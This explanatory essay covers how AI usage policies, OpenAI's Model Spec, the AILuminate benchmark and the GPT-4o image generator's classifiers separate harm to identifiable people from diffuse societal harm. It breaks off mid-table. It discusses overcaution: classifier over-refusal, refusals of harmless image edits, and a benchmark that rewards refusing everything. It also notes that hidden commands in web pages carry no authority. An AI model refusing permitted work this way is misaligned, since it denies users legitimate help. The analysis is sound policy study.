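# How AI Content Policies Separate Harm to Identifiable People from Harm to Society

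## What separates harm to a person from harm to society

Companies that offer generative AI (software that produces text, images, speech or video on request) publish rules for how customers may use it, usually called a usage policy. The rules cover everything from malware to fake product reviews, and many concern outputs that hurt people through their content alone.

Some AI outputs harm a particular person, such as a nude made from a classmate's photograph or a home address that a stranger has dug out of old posts. Others, such as propaganda or fake recordings that gradually erode trust in real ones, harm a whole population without any single victim standing out. Companies write different rules for each kind of harm and enforce them with different tools, largely because only individuals can consent to an output.

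### Persons, groups and the public

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) treats harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and sorts the harms of AI in general by whose interest suffers. Her running example is a biased facial recognition system. It harms the individual who suffers discrimination because of it, and it harms people of colour as a collective because the individual wrongs add up. It also harms society, because even people the system never scans have an interest in living in a country that treats its citizens equally. This interest goes beyond the sum of the individual ones.

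At one end of this scale in content policy, the victim is an identifiable individual, meaning a real person whom someone could recognise or single out from an output, alone or combined with other information. Often the output identifies the person by their likeness, meaning the face, body, voice or other features by which others recognise them. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), by Marchal, Xu and colleagues at Google, collects many cases from press reports of early 2023 to early 2024. Its harassment cases include fake nudes of high-school students and audio clips in which the cloned voices of voice actors read out the actors' own home addresses. Rothman's *Reframing Deepfakes* (2026) cites a video of a fake Tom Hanks advertising dental services. Text can identify a real person without using their likeness, for example when a chatbot works out who writes an anonymous blog. This is known as re-identification.

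Diffuse societal harm is spread over a group or the public, with no single victim who could consent or complain. A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, another of Marchal's cases, briefly unsettled the stock market. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) describes synthetic voices used to report false emergencies to the police, which closes schools and hospitals. An example in text would be thousands of letters to a legislature from constituents who do not exist, and an example in video would be a clip of invented poll workers shredding ballots.

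Harm to a group falls between harm to a person and harm to society. Examples include an essay that calls the members of one religion disloyal, an image generator that draws every burglar with dark skin, and a video of invented refugees looting a shop. None of these identifies a real person. *Generating Harms*, a report by Fergusson, Geoghegan and colleagues for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, mentions robocalls from before the era of voice cloning that warned Black New Yorkers that voting by mail would put their details in the hands of police and debt collectors. Each person who answered had a grievance, but the calls targeted a group. The size of the group matters, because a slur against "the Muslim teachers at the village school" may point to two people whom every parent can name, while the same slur against a faith with millions of followers singles out no one. Companies mostly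 treat harm to large groups as diffuse, since no member can consent on behalf of the rest.

Which harm is more likely depends on the medium. Marchal and colleagues checked whether the output in each case depicted a real person or an invented one, and counted the tactics by medium. Three of their categories involve a real adult by definition: impersonation, altering someone's likeness, and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without their consent. The combined counts are as follows.

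| Medium | Tactics counted | Involving a real adult's identity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 78 | 8 | 10% |
| Image | 86 | 27 | 31% |
| Audio | 51 | 31 | 61% |
| Video | 43 | 34 | 79% |

The figures come from 191 cases reported in the press. Journalists are more likely to cover a faked celebrity than a network of spam accounts, so the shares are probably too high in every row. The figures are also more than two years old. The order of the rows is easier to trust, because a voice or a moving face is convincing mainly when it belongs to a real person.

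### What consent can settle

An identifiable person can consent beforehand, complain afterwards and, where the law allows, claim compensation. The right of publicity, the American legal claim against unauthorised use of one's identity, relies on a person being able to do these things. *Dignity and Deepfakes* (Goodyear, 2026) proposes making platforms liable under this right for hosting misused likenesses, which would require them to remove deepfakes (convincing fake recordings of real people) when notified.

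None of these mechanisms work without a victim. Smuha notes that a user's informed acceptance of a privacy notice does nothing for the people whom a campaign later manipulates with the help of that user's data. Rothman reaches a similar result for deepfakes in her contribution to the Columbia Journal of Law & the Arts' *Deepfakes* (2026) symposium issue. She asks whether the person depicted authorised the fake and whether it deceives the public into taking it for a real recording. She regards a fake that is authorised and not deceptive as presumptively benign. But a politician who licenses a clone of his own voice for phone calls, and then lets voters believe that he made them himself, has deceived the public even though he consented to the fake.

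The two largest developers' rules follow this pattern fairly closely. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) bars the use of someone's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity", so consent lifts that ban. Its ban on election interference has no such exception. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the tracking of people who have agreed to it, for instance in an app they opted into. Its exception for fake personas and impersonation depends on disclosure instead, and covers clearly labelled parody, satire and fiction. Some bans apply even when an identifiable person consents. Anthropic, for example, bans all sexually explicit content, including content whose subject has agreed to it.

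A second difficulty with diffuse harm is that it often appears only across many outputs. Smuha observes that a single use of a harmful practice may be nearly harmless while repeated use is not, that the effects may take years to show, and that responsibility becomes unclear when many people each contribute a little. Ten thousand flattering restaurant reviews posted from one laptop are fraud, even if each would be unremarkable alone. Similarly, tailoring a political message to one voter becomes a different kind of act when a machine writes a million such messages.

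Diffuse harm is hard to count. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to grade reports of AI incidents in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Its maintainers say the scale rates individual incidents and so misses harms that build up over many events, such as labour displacement. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) is a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. Among harms that reach beyond the child directly affected, it lists 476 cases of toxic or demeaning portrayals of groups and 298 of danger to public safety, but only 24 of damage to the information ecosystem. That last figure may be low for a similar reason, since few people file a report when they become a little more cynical.

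Smuha names three weaknesses of relying on individuals to enforce their rights. People often do not know that a system has harmed them. Even if they know, the injury may be too small to justify a lawsuit. They may also trade their rights away for some convenience. She therefore looks to environmental law, where authorities assess projects in advance and citizens can challenge a decision without proving that it injured them personally.

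### Outputs that do both

Many of the best-known fakes harm both a person and society. Days before an election in Slovakia, someone posted a fake recording of a party leader discussing how to rig the vote. The party lost, though that does not show the recording was the reason. According to Fergusson and colleagues, such material harms the candidate through shame and a damaged reputation, and everybody else through weaker trust in elections. They also cite videos that put female Bangladeshi opposition politicians in bikinis. In one of Marchal's cases, high-school students made a racist deepfake of a principal threatening Black students, which wronged the principal, the threatened students and, through them, Black people as a group.

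Harm to a person and harm to society often overlap. Of the 20 cases in which Marchal and colleagues found an altered likeness, 12 aimed to sway public opinion. So did 20 of the 56 impersonations, including a robocall in President Biden's cloned voice. Researchers also disagree about how to classify some harms. Rothman counts a ruined reputation among the injuries to the person depicted, while *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* groups reputational harm with the wider, external effects. A company may therefore need to check one output for both kinds of harm, and a signed consent form addresses only the harm to the person depicted.

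In an early attempt to classify these harms, *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) of the University of Oxford study what happens when a model has trained on enough pictures of someone to reproduce that person's features photorealistically. They sort the resulting harms into seven groups, although their conclusion names only six. The distinctions they draw are more useful for policy. They separate generating a likeness from distributing it, since different companies control the two steps. They introduce "indexical sufficiency", which is whether an output carries enough features to point to one particular person. They also distinguish harm in what a picture shows from harm that depends on context. A fake nude is degrading wherever it appears, whereas a fake portrait in a business suit does no damage until someone uses it in an investment scam.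 For harm to society, they borrow the word "illocutionary" from the philosophy of language, where an illocution is the act a speaker performs by speaking, such as giving an order or making an announcement. A fake of a president declaring martial law would fit the term. Because the taxonomy starts from likeness, it leaves out propaganda with invented faces and the unmasking of an anonymous writer.

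### How a system can tell that a person is real

To apply a rule about real people, a company needs some way to detect one. Four signals are available, and each fails differently.

A name is the easiest sign to check for when deciding whether a request concerns a particular person. Software can compare the name with a list of public figures, people prominent enough that policies allow more speech about them but often protect their faces more strictly. But thousands of people can share a name, users misspell names on purpose, and most victims of school bullying aren't on the list.

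An uploaded photo or recording is stronger evidence, because private people appear in uploads as often as famous ones. It shows that there is a face or a voice, but not whose it is. The user may have uploaded a selfie, a portrait of an ancestor or a face that another model invented.

A system can identify a person by matching a face or voice to one they have enrolled, meaning registered for later recognition. YouTube offers a version of this. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*, creators in its partner programme can find videos that use their likeness and request removal. The method covers only people who have enrolled, and it requires the company to store biometric data about them.

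Context can identify a person without a name or picture. "My ex-wife", a street, an employer and a hair colour may together identify one woman exactly. Software can recognise such cases only from context, which is also the hardest signal for it to interpret because fiction can contain similar details.

All four concern whether a real person is involved. Consent is a separate question, which companies settle in one of two ways. Under attested consent, the user merely states that the person depicted has agreed. Under verified consent, the system checks with that person, for example through a live recording.

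### Where companies apply the rules

The usage policy comes first and has the least effect by itself. It sets out the limits for honest customers and gives the company grounds for closing an account. Developers then train the model to decline certain requests. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs or outputs into categories such as "real person" and "no real person", can check a request before the model answers, or check the finished picture before the user receives it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that run alongside a conversation. When one flags a likely violation, the system can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply.

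Account review covers a customer's conduct over time and can end in a warning or a ban. Takedown comes last, when a platform removes a published item, usually because someone has complained.

Which of these layers works best depends on the kind of harm. Takedown works well when there is an identifiable victim, who has a reason to complain and can point to the item. Classifiers also work well for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because companies generally forbid it whatever the user plans to do with it, and the violation is visible in the output. An influence campaign may contain no output that anyone would block on its own, so Anthropic uses software to summarize individual interactions and then search the summaries for conduct that looks "violative only in aggregate".

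### Why most blocks can be wrong

A classifier's recall is the share of violating items that it catches, and its precision is the share of flagged items that actually violate the rules. Over-refusal is blocking requests that the policy allows. A safeguard can have very high recall and very low precision at the same time.

A hypothetical image service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 violate its rule on real people. Its classifier catches 96% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless requests.

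| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating requests | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Allowed requests | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 20,940 | 979,060 | 1,000,000 |

Of 20,940 blocks, 960 are correct, a precision of 4.6%, so more than nineteen out of twenty blocked users did nothing wrong. Precision is this low because violations are rare, and 2% of the 999,000 harmless requests is far more than 96% of the 1,000 violations. If 100,000 of the million requests broke the rule, the same classifier would have a precision of 84%. At the original rate, it would have to flag only about 0.1% of harmless requests, instead of 2%, for half the blocks to be right.

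This is one reason Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, and OpenAI lets people appeal. If a second classifier with the same error rates checked only the 20,940 flagged requests, precision would rise to about 70% and recall would fall to 92%. That assumes the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because both will tend to misjudge the same ambiguous requests.

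How much over-refusal a company should accept depends on whom the errors hurt. With NCII, each of the 40 missed requests may mean a real woman whose fake nude is now circulating, and a company can reasonably annoy many customers to prevent that. With political satire, the 19,980 wrong blocks are themselves a harm to public debate. For much diffuse harm, nobody can count the errors, because that requires a correct label for every request. The correct label for a letter to a newspaper in an invented name, for example, depends on the ten thousand other letters the same sender ordered.

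## Written rules for chatbots: OpenAI's Model Spec and the AILuminate hazard list

Counting a classifier's mistakes requires a written rule for which replies are violations. For chatbots that produce text, one of the most detailed public sets of rules is the Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) describes how the models behind ChatGPT and its developer products should behave. Unlike a usage policy, which binds customers, the Model Spec sets out which requests the model should fulfil, which it should decline and what it should offer instead. Most clauses come with sample requests and examples of good and bad replies. The text is partly a target, and OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it can be up to about three months ahead of what the models do.

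### Levels of authority

OpenAI assigns a level of authority to every clause in the Model Spec and every instruction in a conversation. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. Root rules come only from OpenAI's own text, and no message can override them. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products, for example to suit a user's age. Next come instructions from developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, followed by instructions from users. Guidelines rank lowest because even an implicit request can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear. Quoted text, attached files and web pages have no authority by default, so the model should ignore commands hidden in them.

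Before answering, the model should gather every instruction that might apply. It should then discard any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that look like mistakes. If two Root rules conflict, it should default to doing nothing.

A developer building a comedy app can instruct the model to insult users who ask for it. This overrides the default against abuse, so the model can mock a user's haircut. But if the user asks for jokes that demean a colleague's religion, a Root rule blocks them, whatever the developer wrote. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, calls this structure "deontological", a term from ethics for following fixed rules instead of weighing consequences. Under this structure, a clause's rank depends on the type of content, not on how much damage a particular reply would do.

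OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI called the top level Platform until September 2025 and gave it the same authority as System. It then renamed the level Root and placed it above System, so even OpenAI's own messages within a conversation cannot lift a Root rule. In October 2025 it extended the self-harm clause to delusions and mania, and in December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17. The newest revision, of August 18, 2026, covers how models should relate to teenagers, how they should handle false premises and how clearly they should state their limits. The notes list no changes to the clauses on privacy, hateful content, abuse or political persuasion, though each also lists small unspecified edits. The October 2025 wording of those four clauses is therefore probably close to the current one.

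### Privacy, hate and abuse

The privacy clause is a Root-level rule. The model must not give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is already online. Whether information is private depends partly on the person's role. The model may give out the office phone number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal mobile number. It should list estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their contact details, because they advertise for business. It should not compile the home addresses and social security numbers of a company's employees, even if these have leaked.

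Consent plays almost no part in this clause. The model decides by the type of information and does not have to find out whether the mayor minds. An exception for material that the user supplies loosens the rule further. If a user supplies an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers, the model should produce it. OpenAI reasons that reformatting data the user already has adds little risk, and it instructs the model to assume that the user has the right to provide it. This is weaker than attested consent, because the user does not even have to claim that the alumni agreed. The assumption is reasonable for a class reunion, but it is a poor choice when someone wants to make a leaked list sortable.

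The clause on hateful content, also at Root, protects people on the basis of race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and similar characteristics. It covers slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanises them. A reply may quote such material for analysis or teaching if it gives context and does not endorse the material. The exception for supplied material also applies, so the chatbot may translate a hateful leaflet for a user.

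The rule against abusing an individual ranks much lower. The model should avoid gratuitous insults and harassment "unless explicitly instructed", provided that the instruction breaks no other rule. This is a User-level default, so an ordinary user can switch it off. In OpenAI's example, a short, balding professor of computer science asks to be roasted, and the model should joke about his height and hairline.

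OpenAI's paired examples show the boundary between the two clauses. OpenAI expects the model to write an advertisement for a flatmate in Brooklyn that excludes parents but not one that excludes white people. If a user who taunts a boy at school for being gay asks for new taunts, the model should not write any about the boy's identity. The request targets one identifiable child, but the clause that protects him is about groups. The clause on abuse might not have been enough, since the user explicitly asked for insults.

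Part of this ranking follows from who can consent. A person can agree to jokes about his own hairline, but no gay person can agree to slurs on behalf of all gay people. Consent doesn't explain the whole ranking, though. Privacy is at Root even though a person can choose to share her own phone number. This is plausibly because a stalker with an address can do physical harm, and nobody can make an address private again once it is out. The clause on hateful content also has no exception for a target who agrees, so as written, a chatbot should refuse a Jewish comedian who wants antisemitic slurs in his own roast, just as it should refuse a bully.

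The clause on abuse has a bigger gap. A user can lift its restriction even when someone else is the target. OpenAI's example concerns a man mocking himself, but the wording also seems to let a user request a cruel poem about a named colleague, unless the request reveals an illegal purpose such as criminal harassment. With such a poem, the person giving permission would also be the one doing the harm.

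### Political persuasion aimed at one person or one group

A root-level rule also prohibits the model from producing content specifically designed to manipulate the political views of particular individuals or demographic groups. The model may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the party or issue, as long as the text does not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group.

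OpenAI illustrates the rule with example requests. If a user asks for a persuasive speech for "Candidate X", the model should write it. If a user asks for a letter that plays on the insecurities of "my neighbor John" to turn him against the mayor, the model should decline and offer a persuasive letter that is not aimed at John. The model should also decline to write social media posts that stir up anti-government feeling among 18-to-25-year-olds in Great Britain by stressing their economic anxieties, and offer posts about personal finance and the British economy for a general audience instead.

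One user in the Model Spec's examples is a 41-year-old father of two daughters who leans towards Candidate X and wants the model to change his mind. The model would break the rules by refusing outright or by building a case to win him over. It should give him neutral information on the subjects he cares about, along with the general arguments that the other side's supporters make. OpenAI explains that if the model tailored a case to him, anyone could get around the rule by "pretending to be the person they want to manipulate".

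Under that explanation, the father's agreement to be persuaded does not count because the model cannot check that he is the man he describes. Yet the professor's word was enough to get a roast, even though anyone could get jokes about a short, balding colleague by describing him in the first person. OpenAI evidently considers an insult obtained by pretence a small enough harm to risk, and tailored political persuasion a larger one.

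It is unclear whom the rule protects. John is an identifiable person who has not consented and would have reason to complain if he found out. The young Britons are a group of millions, and in the father's case there may be no victim at all. OpenAI justifies the rule by its effect on society, citing the "integrity of civic conversations" and caution about models that are getting better at persuading. The rule covers John's case because the letter would use his private weaknesses to influence his vote. It would not cover a letter that used the same weaknesses to sell him a car.

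The rule also covers requests that most people wouldn't call manipulation. One request OpenAI forbids is for a letter to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, and it doesn't mention lying or playing on fears. A tenants' association that wants an honest leaflet on rent for student voters is making a similar request. Campaigns have always spoken differently to pensioners and students, so refusing such requests somewhat hinders ordinary political work, even if the user can still get a general leaflet.

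A campaign can get tailored persuasion from a chatbot without asking for it. Suppose a campaign worker asks for twenty letters to a general audience, each about a different worry, such as rent, tuition or energy bills. All twenty are allowed. He then uses his own voter database to send each of 50,000 people the letter that fits them, so every voter gets a targeted message even though the model wrote only for a general audience.

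OpenAI leaves this problem to its usage policies, which, as the Model Spec notes, forbid political campaigning and lobbying, including political messaging at scale. It treats spam and scams the same way, because such violations concern "how content is used after it is generated". As OpenAI points out, a model has access only to the current interaction and rarely has information about what the user will do next. It might detect a single order for 50,000 letters, but it can't detect 50,000 orders from different accounts. The clause therefore protects John from a single letter, while protecting the public from large numbers of letters depends on people and software that monitor accounts.

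### Anthropic's wording

Anthropic's August 2025 policy also barred uses that involve "voter and campaign targeting". Since November 12, 2026, campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). In politics, the company now mainly prohibits deception, intimidation and disruption of elections.

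The new version also combines rules on deceptive campaigns, political or commercial, that had been scattered over several sections. The combined section bans fake personas and hidden sponsorship, as well as building tools for a deceptive campaign or selling such a campaign as a service. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that had used its Claude models to run fake accounts and invented news sites.

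Several clauses cover both individuals and groups. Users may not spread misleading information about "a group, entity, or person", or conspiracy stories meant to target any of them. They may not coordinate harassment of an individual or a group, or promote discrimination against either based on attributes such as race, caste or disability. With such clauses, Anthropic does not have to decide whether a slur against the two Muslim teachers at a school targets the teachers or their religion.

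Other clauses protect only individuals, such as the bans on bullying and humiliation, on collecting private contact details, and on building personal profiles for sale without the subjects' knowledge and consent. The clause on unmasking anonymous people bans identifying someone from pseudonymous activity "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm", so it does not limit what a model may infer about an anonymous writer for other reasons.

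The two companies' rules give different results for similar requests:

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| An honest leaflet aimed at voters aged 18 to 25 | The model should decline | No clause against it |
| A persuasive speech for a general audience | The model should write it | No clause against it |
| 50,000 honest messages to voters that disclose their artificial origin | Usage policy forbids it | No clause against it, unless it amounts to spam |
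| 50,000 letters signed by invented constituents | Usage policy forbids it | Usage policy forbids it |

OpenAI objects to tailoring and volume even when the message is true, while Anthropic objects only to concealment or falsehood. Anthropic's approach leaves more room for ordinary campaigning. It is also harder to enforce, because a leaflet's target group is often clear from the request, but someone may add a false signature only after the text has left the system.

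Anthropic enforces its election rules with automated classifiers. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of conversations in the United States concerned elections or voting, and requests that broke the election rules appeared in roughly 0.002%. Applied to the whole sample, that rate amounts to five conversations. At the error rates of the hypothetical image service's classifier, finding them would produce about 5,000 false alarms, or roughly a thousand for each correct flag. The five conversations may come from five curious individuals or be one small part of an operation spread over many accounts, and the share alone is not enough to tell which.

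### Testing a model against its own rules

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested whether OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, using 596 short conversations that covered 225 of its individual requirements. GPT-5 Thinking read each reply together with the Model Spec and a short note on what compliance meant in that case. It scored each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the researchers counted the reply as compliant only if the median score was 6 or 7.

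GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, complied with the Model Spec in 72% of cases. GPT-5 Thinking reached 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Part of the improvement comes from the test itself, because OpenAI had changed the Model Spec after training the older models. The test used everyday text conversations, with no images and no users trying to trick the model.

These scores average over very different rules, including rules about style and helpfulness. With 596 conversations for 225 requirements, each requirement gets an average of between two and three. That is enough to reveal a clause that a model regularly ignores, but not to distinguish a privacy rule that it breaks once in a hundred requests from one that it breaks once in ten thousand. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores do not weight cases by importance or by how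 often they occur in real use.

### AILuminate's twelve hazards

AILuminate comes from outside the companies it grades. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and academics best known for speed tests of AI hardware, released version 1.0 in December 2024. The benchmark contains 24,000 written prompts, half of them public for practice and half hidden for the official test. The system under test answers each prompt once, and a set of evaluator models judges whether each answer violates the standard. The top grade, "excellent", requires a violation rate below 0.1%. Lower grades depend on how the system compares with a reference system.

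MLCommons defines twelve hazards by what a reply contains or encourages. Defamation covers replies that are verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. Privacy covers replies containing sensitive, nonpublic personal information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security. Hate covers replies that demean or dehumanise people because of sensitive personal characteristics, such as race, religion or disability.

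Only the definitions of defamation and privacy cannot be met without an identifiable individual. The remaining ten vary in who suffers:

| Who must be harmed under the definition | Hazards |
|---|---|
| A particular person | Defamation; privacy |
| A particular owner of rights, often a company | Intellectual property |
| Nobody in particular, though real cases often have an individual victim | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; non-violent crimes; hate |
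| Mainly the user who relies on the reply | Suicide and self-harm; specialised advice |
| Large numbers of people at once | Indiscriminate weapons |
| Nobody | Sexual content |

The placement of some hazards is debatable. Specialised advice covers elections as well as health, law and finance, and a wrong polling date harms both the voter who believes it and the election. The same definition covers hate directed at one classmate and hate directed at a whole religion, much as in Anthropic's combined clauses.

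Defamation has no close equivalent among the Model Spec clauses discussed above. OpenAI lists damaging false statements about a person as an example of an execution error, meaning a mistake by the model, rather than a harmful instruction. This matters for testing because a refusal rule can stop a model from following an instruction to lie about a councillor, but not from making a false statement that it fails to identify as false.

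None of AILuminate's twelve hazard categories is specifically for propaganda, fake grassroots campaigns or politically targeted messages, so the benchmark has no counterpart to OpenAI's rule about John. A chatbot could write him the letter without lowering its grade, as long as the letter contained no defamation, slur or other listed hazard.

Grading one reply at a time works well when the words themselves are harmful, as with a slur or instructions for a weapon. For the two hazards that require a real victim, the evaluator also needs facts from outside the conversation. A reply that gives a woman's name and street address may be a leak, an invention by the model, or the contact details from her own business website, and the text could be identical in all three cases. The reply also doesn't show whether she agreed to the disclosure. Similarly, an evaluator has to look up whether a councillor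 took bribes, if the answer is public at all.

The benchmark also counts only violations, so a chatbot that refused every request would earn the top grade. Guo and Wolfe's test avoids this problem by counting a refusal as a failure wherever the Model Spec requires an answer, such as when a user asks for the office number of Toronto's mayor.

Evaluators that judge one response at a time also miss stereotypes in ordinary text, but for a different reason. If a user asks for a story about a burglar and the chatbot gives him a foreign name, no reader could fairly mark the story as hateful, because some burglars in fiction have foreign names. If the chatbot does this in 900 of 1,000 such stories, it has a bias that anyone could measure by counting names, even though an evaluator would have been right to pass each story.

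## ChatGPT's image generator: spotting real people in pictures

Image generators can show the same kind of bias across many pictures. They can also make a picture of a real person's face that passes for a photograph, and a single such picture can hurt that person. Invented stories rarely carry this risk.

OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* on March 25, 2025, when it built a new image generator into ChatGPT. A system card is a developer's report on a model's risks, safeguards and test results. This one contains a test for each problem. The first measures how well a classifier recognises photorealistic people in an uploaded image, and the second measures how much the people in 20 generated images vary.

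OpenAI has since released several newer versions, which have become better at keeping a real face intact while changing everything around it. OpenAI's *Uus ChatGPT Images on kohal* (2025), the Estonian announcement of version 1.5, promised edits that leave people's appearance unchanged. Version 2.0 followed in April 2026 and version 2.5 in September. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertised version 2.5 as better at preserving the subjects of reference photos. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published on November 4, people now create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. If one in a million were a harmful fake of a real person, there would be 4,000 such fakes a week.

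### From blocking public figures to an opt-out

OpenAI's earlier DALL·E image generators had filters meant to prevent any picture of a public figure. Such a ban is simple, but it stops a history teacher from making a picture of Winston Churchill at a map table, or a satirist from showing the president dressed as a Roman emperor. The March 2025 generator could often draw famous people from a name alone, and OpenAI decided not to block pictures of adults. These pictures followed the same rules as edits of uploaded photographs, including limits on erotic, violent and hateful content. OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18, and adult public figures could opt out of appearing in generated pictures.

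In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang (2025), who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the change. She wanted the rules to treat everyone alike, and she did not want the company to decide who is important enough for special treatment. A ban on public figures requires someone at OpenAI to decide whether a regional judge or a woman briefly famous on TikTok counts as one, whereas people add themselves to an opt-out list.

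Jang also argued that companies dwell on the harm they can imagine and overlook the small benefits they prevent. She thinks it is a mistake to ask whether better memes are worth having if someone could use them to hurt people, because people shouldn't have to justify everyday fun against a hypothetical worst case. Refusals can also insult people. Without clear guidelines, the model previously refused to make a person in a picture heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian, which implied that being heavy or looking Asian was offensive.

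The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggests other motives as well. Competitors were more permissive, with xAI placing almost no restrictions on images in Grok 3, and AI companies in the United States were under political pressure to moderate less. These motives don't make Jang's arguments wrong, but they help to explain the timing.

The main objection to an opt-out is that it puts the burden on the person depicted. A politician has to learn that the generator can draw her, find out about the opt-out list, and ask to join it, then do the same at every other company with an image generator. Until she opts out, OpenAI in effect treats her silence as permission. Smuha pointed out, about individual rights in general, that people often do not know a system affects them. A senator has staff who can watch for this, but a village councillor or a murder victim's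 mother who was in the news for a week does not.

It is also unclear who can join the opt-out list. Jang wrote that it was open to anyone the models can depict, while the system card mentions only public figures. The generator can depict anybody once a user uploads a photograph, so Jang's description would include private people. To honour their opt-outs, OpenAI would have to compare uploaded faces with those on the list, and the card describes no such step.

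Requiring permission first would have its own drawback, because users could caricature only the politicians who had agreed to be drawn. Even an opt-out gives politicians more control than they have over newspaper cartoonists, since a president who opts out blocks satire as well as fakes. OpenAI chose the opposite default for public figures in its video app, Sora 2.

OpenAI's image generator also refuses by default to make pictures in the style of a living artist, without the artist having to ask. In March 2025 it therefore protected a living painter's style more strongly than a living politician's face.

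Whichever default a company chooses, it does not help voters misled by a fake photograph that the candidate himself likes.

### What the classifier detects in an upload

When a request includes a name, OpenAI knows whom the user wants to see, but uploaded photographs often come without names. OpenAI therefore adapted a classifier it had built to detect minors in uploads to Sora, its video generator. The new version classifies each upload as showing no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult, or a photorealistic child. At launch, users could edit photographs of adults within the general rules but could not edit photographs of children.

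OpenAI tested the classifier on nearly 4,000 images, about half of which showed photorealistic people.

| Class | Images that belong in it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any photorealistic person | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

At a recall of 0.99, the classifier missed only about 20 of the 2,033 images with people. At a precision of 0.905, it also flagged about 210 images without a photorealistic person, roughly 11% of all such images.

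The figures for adults look much worse. The classifier labelled about 713 of the 919 adults correctly and about 206 incorrectly. It overlooked only about 20 people in total, so at most about 20 of those 206 adults can have been labelled "no photorealistic person". The only other wrong label was "child", so the classifier must have taken the remaining 186 or so, about one adult in five, for children.

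OpenAI deliberately tuned the classifier to label borderline cases "child", because stopping a 25-year-old woman from editing her own holiday photo is far less harmful than letting a stranger edit a photo of a 14-year-old girl. With this tuning, the classifier recognised 97% of the children but still missed about 33. For the same reason, an image that shows both an adult and a child should be labelled "child", so at launch parents could not edit most family photographs.

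The precision figures apply only to a test set in which half the images show people. At the same error rates, about half of the flags would be wrong if one upload in ten showed a person, and fewer than 3% would be wrong if eight in ten did. The card does not give the actual share of uploads that show people.

Even a perfect version of this classifier would detect only whether an image contains something resembling a photograph of a person. It does not identify the person or determine whether they consented. The card also does not describe any step at which the user must attest to that consent.

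The classifier is not designed to flag people who are recognisable but not photorealistic. Pupils would recognise a cartoon of their teacher with his bow tie and moustache in front of the school gate, but it contains no photorealistic person. In Bariach, Hogan and McBride's terms, the cartoon has indexical sufficiency without photorealism.

For adults, OpenAI's protection depends mainly on what the finished picture shows. The company has heightened safeguards against sexual deepfakes, which xAI's Grok later became notorious for producing. Bullying is harder to detect, and OpenAI admits that users may find ways to harass someone that only the target would notice. For example, a friendly drawing of an elephant in a yellow raincoat would pass a filter, but it is cruel to the one girl in the class who wears a yellow raincoat. People can report abuse through OpenAI's help centre, but this again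 leaves the work to the victim.

### Why the bias test needs 20 pictures

The bias test checks for a harm that appears only across many pictures. OpenAI gave the generator prompts that leave a person's characteristics open, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and prompts for groups, such as three construction workers. It ran each prompt 20 times and sorted the people in the pictures by gender, race and skin tone.

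OpenAI then calculated two measures for each characteristic. One is the share of prompts whose 20 pictures did not all fall into the same class, for example because the doctors included both men and women. The other is Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the pictures are spread over the possible classes. On OpenAI's scale, it is 0 if every picture falls into the same class and 1 if all classes are equally common.

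Suppose that 17 of the 20 doctors are men and 3 are women, which gives shares of 0.85 and 0.15. To get the entropy, multiply each share by the base-2 logarithm of its inverse and add the results:

H = 0.85 × log₂(1/0.85) + 0.15 × log₂(1/0.15)
= 0.85 × 0.234 + 0.15 × 2.737
= 0.199 + 0.411
= 0.61

Ten men and ten women would give 1, and 20 men would give 0. A single picture always gives 0 because it falls entirely into one class, so it takes several pictures to distinguish a biased generator from an unbiased one. OpenAI uses seven classes for race, which raises the formula's maximum to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Dividing the result by that number puts it back on a scale from 0 to 1.

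These are the results for prompts that ask for one person:

| | DALL·E 3 | Generator of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 86% / 14% | 79% / 21% |
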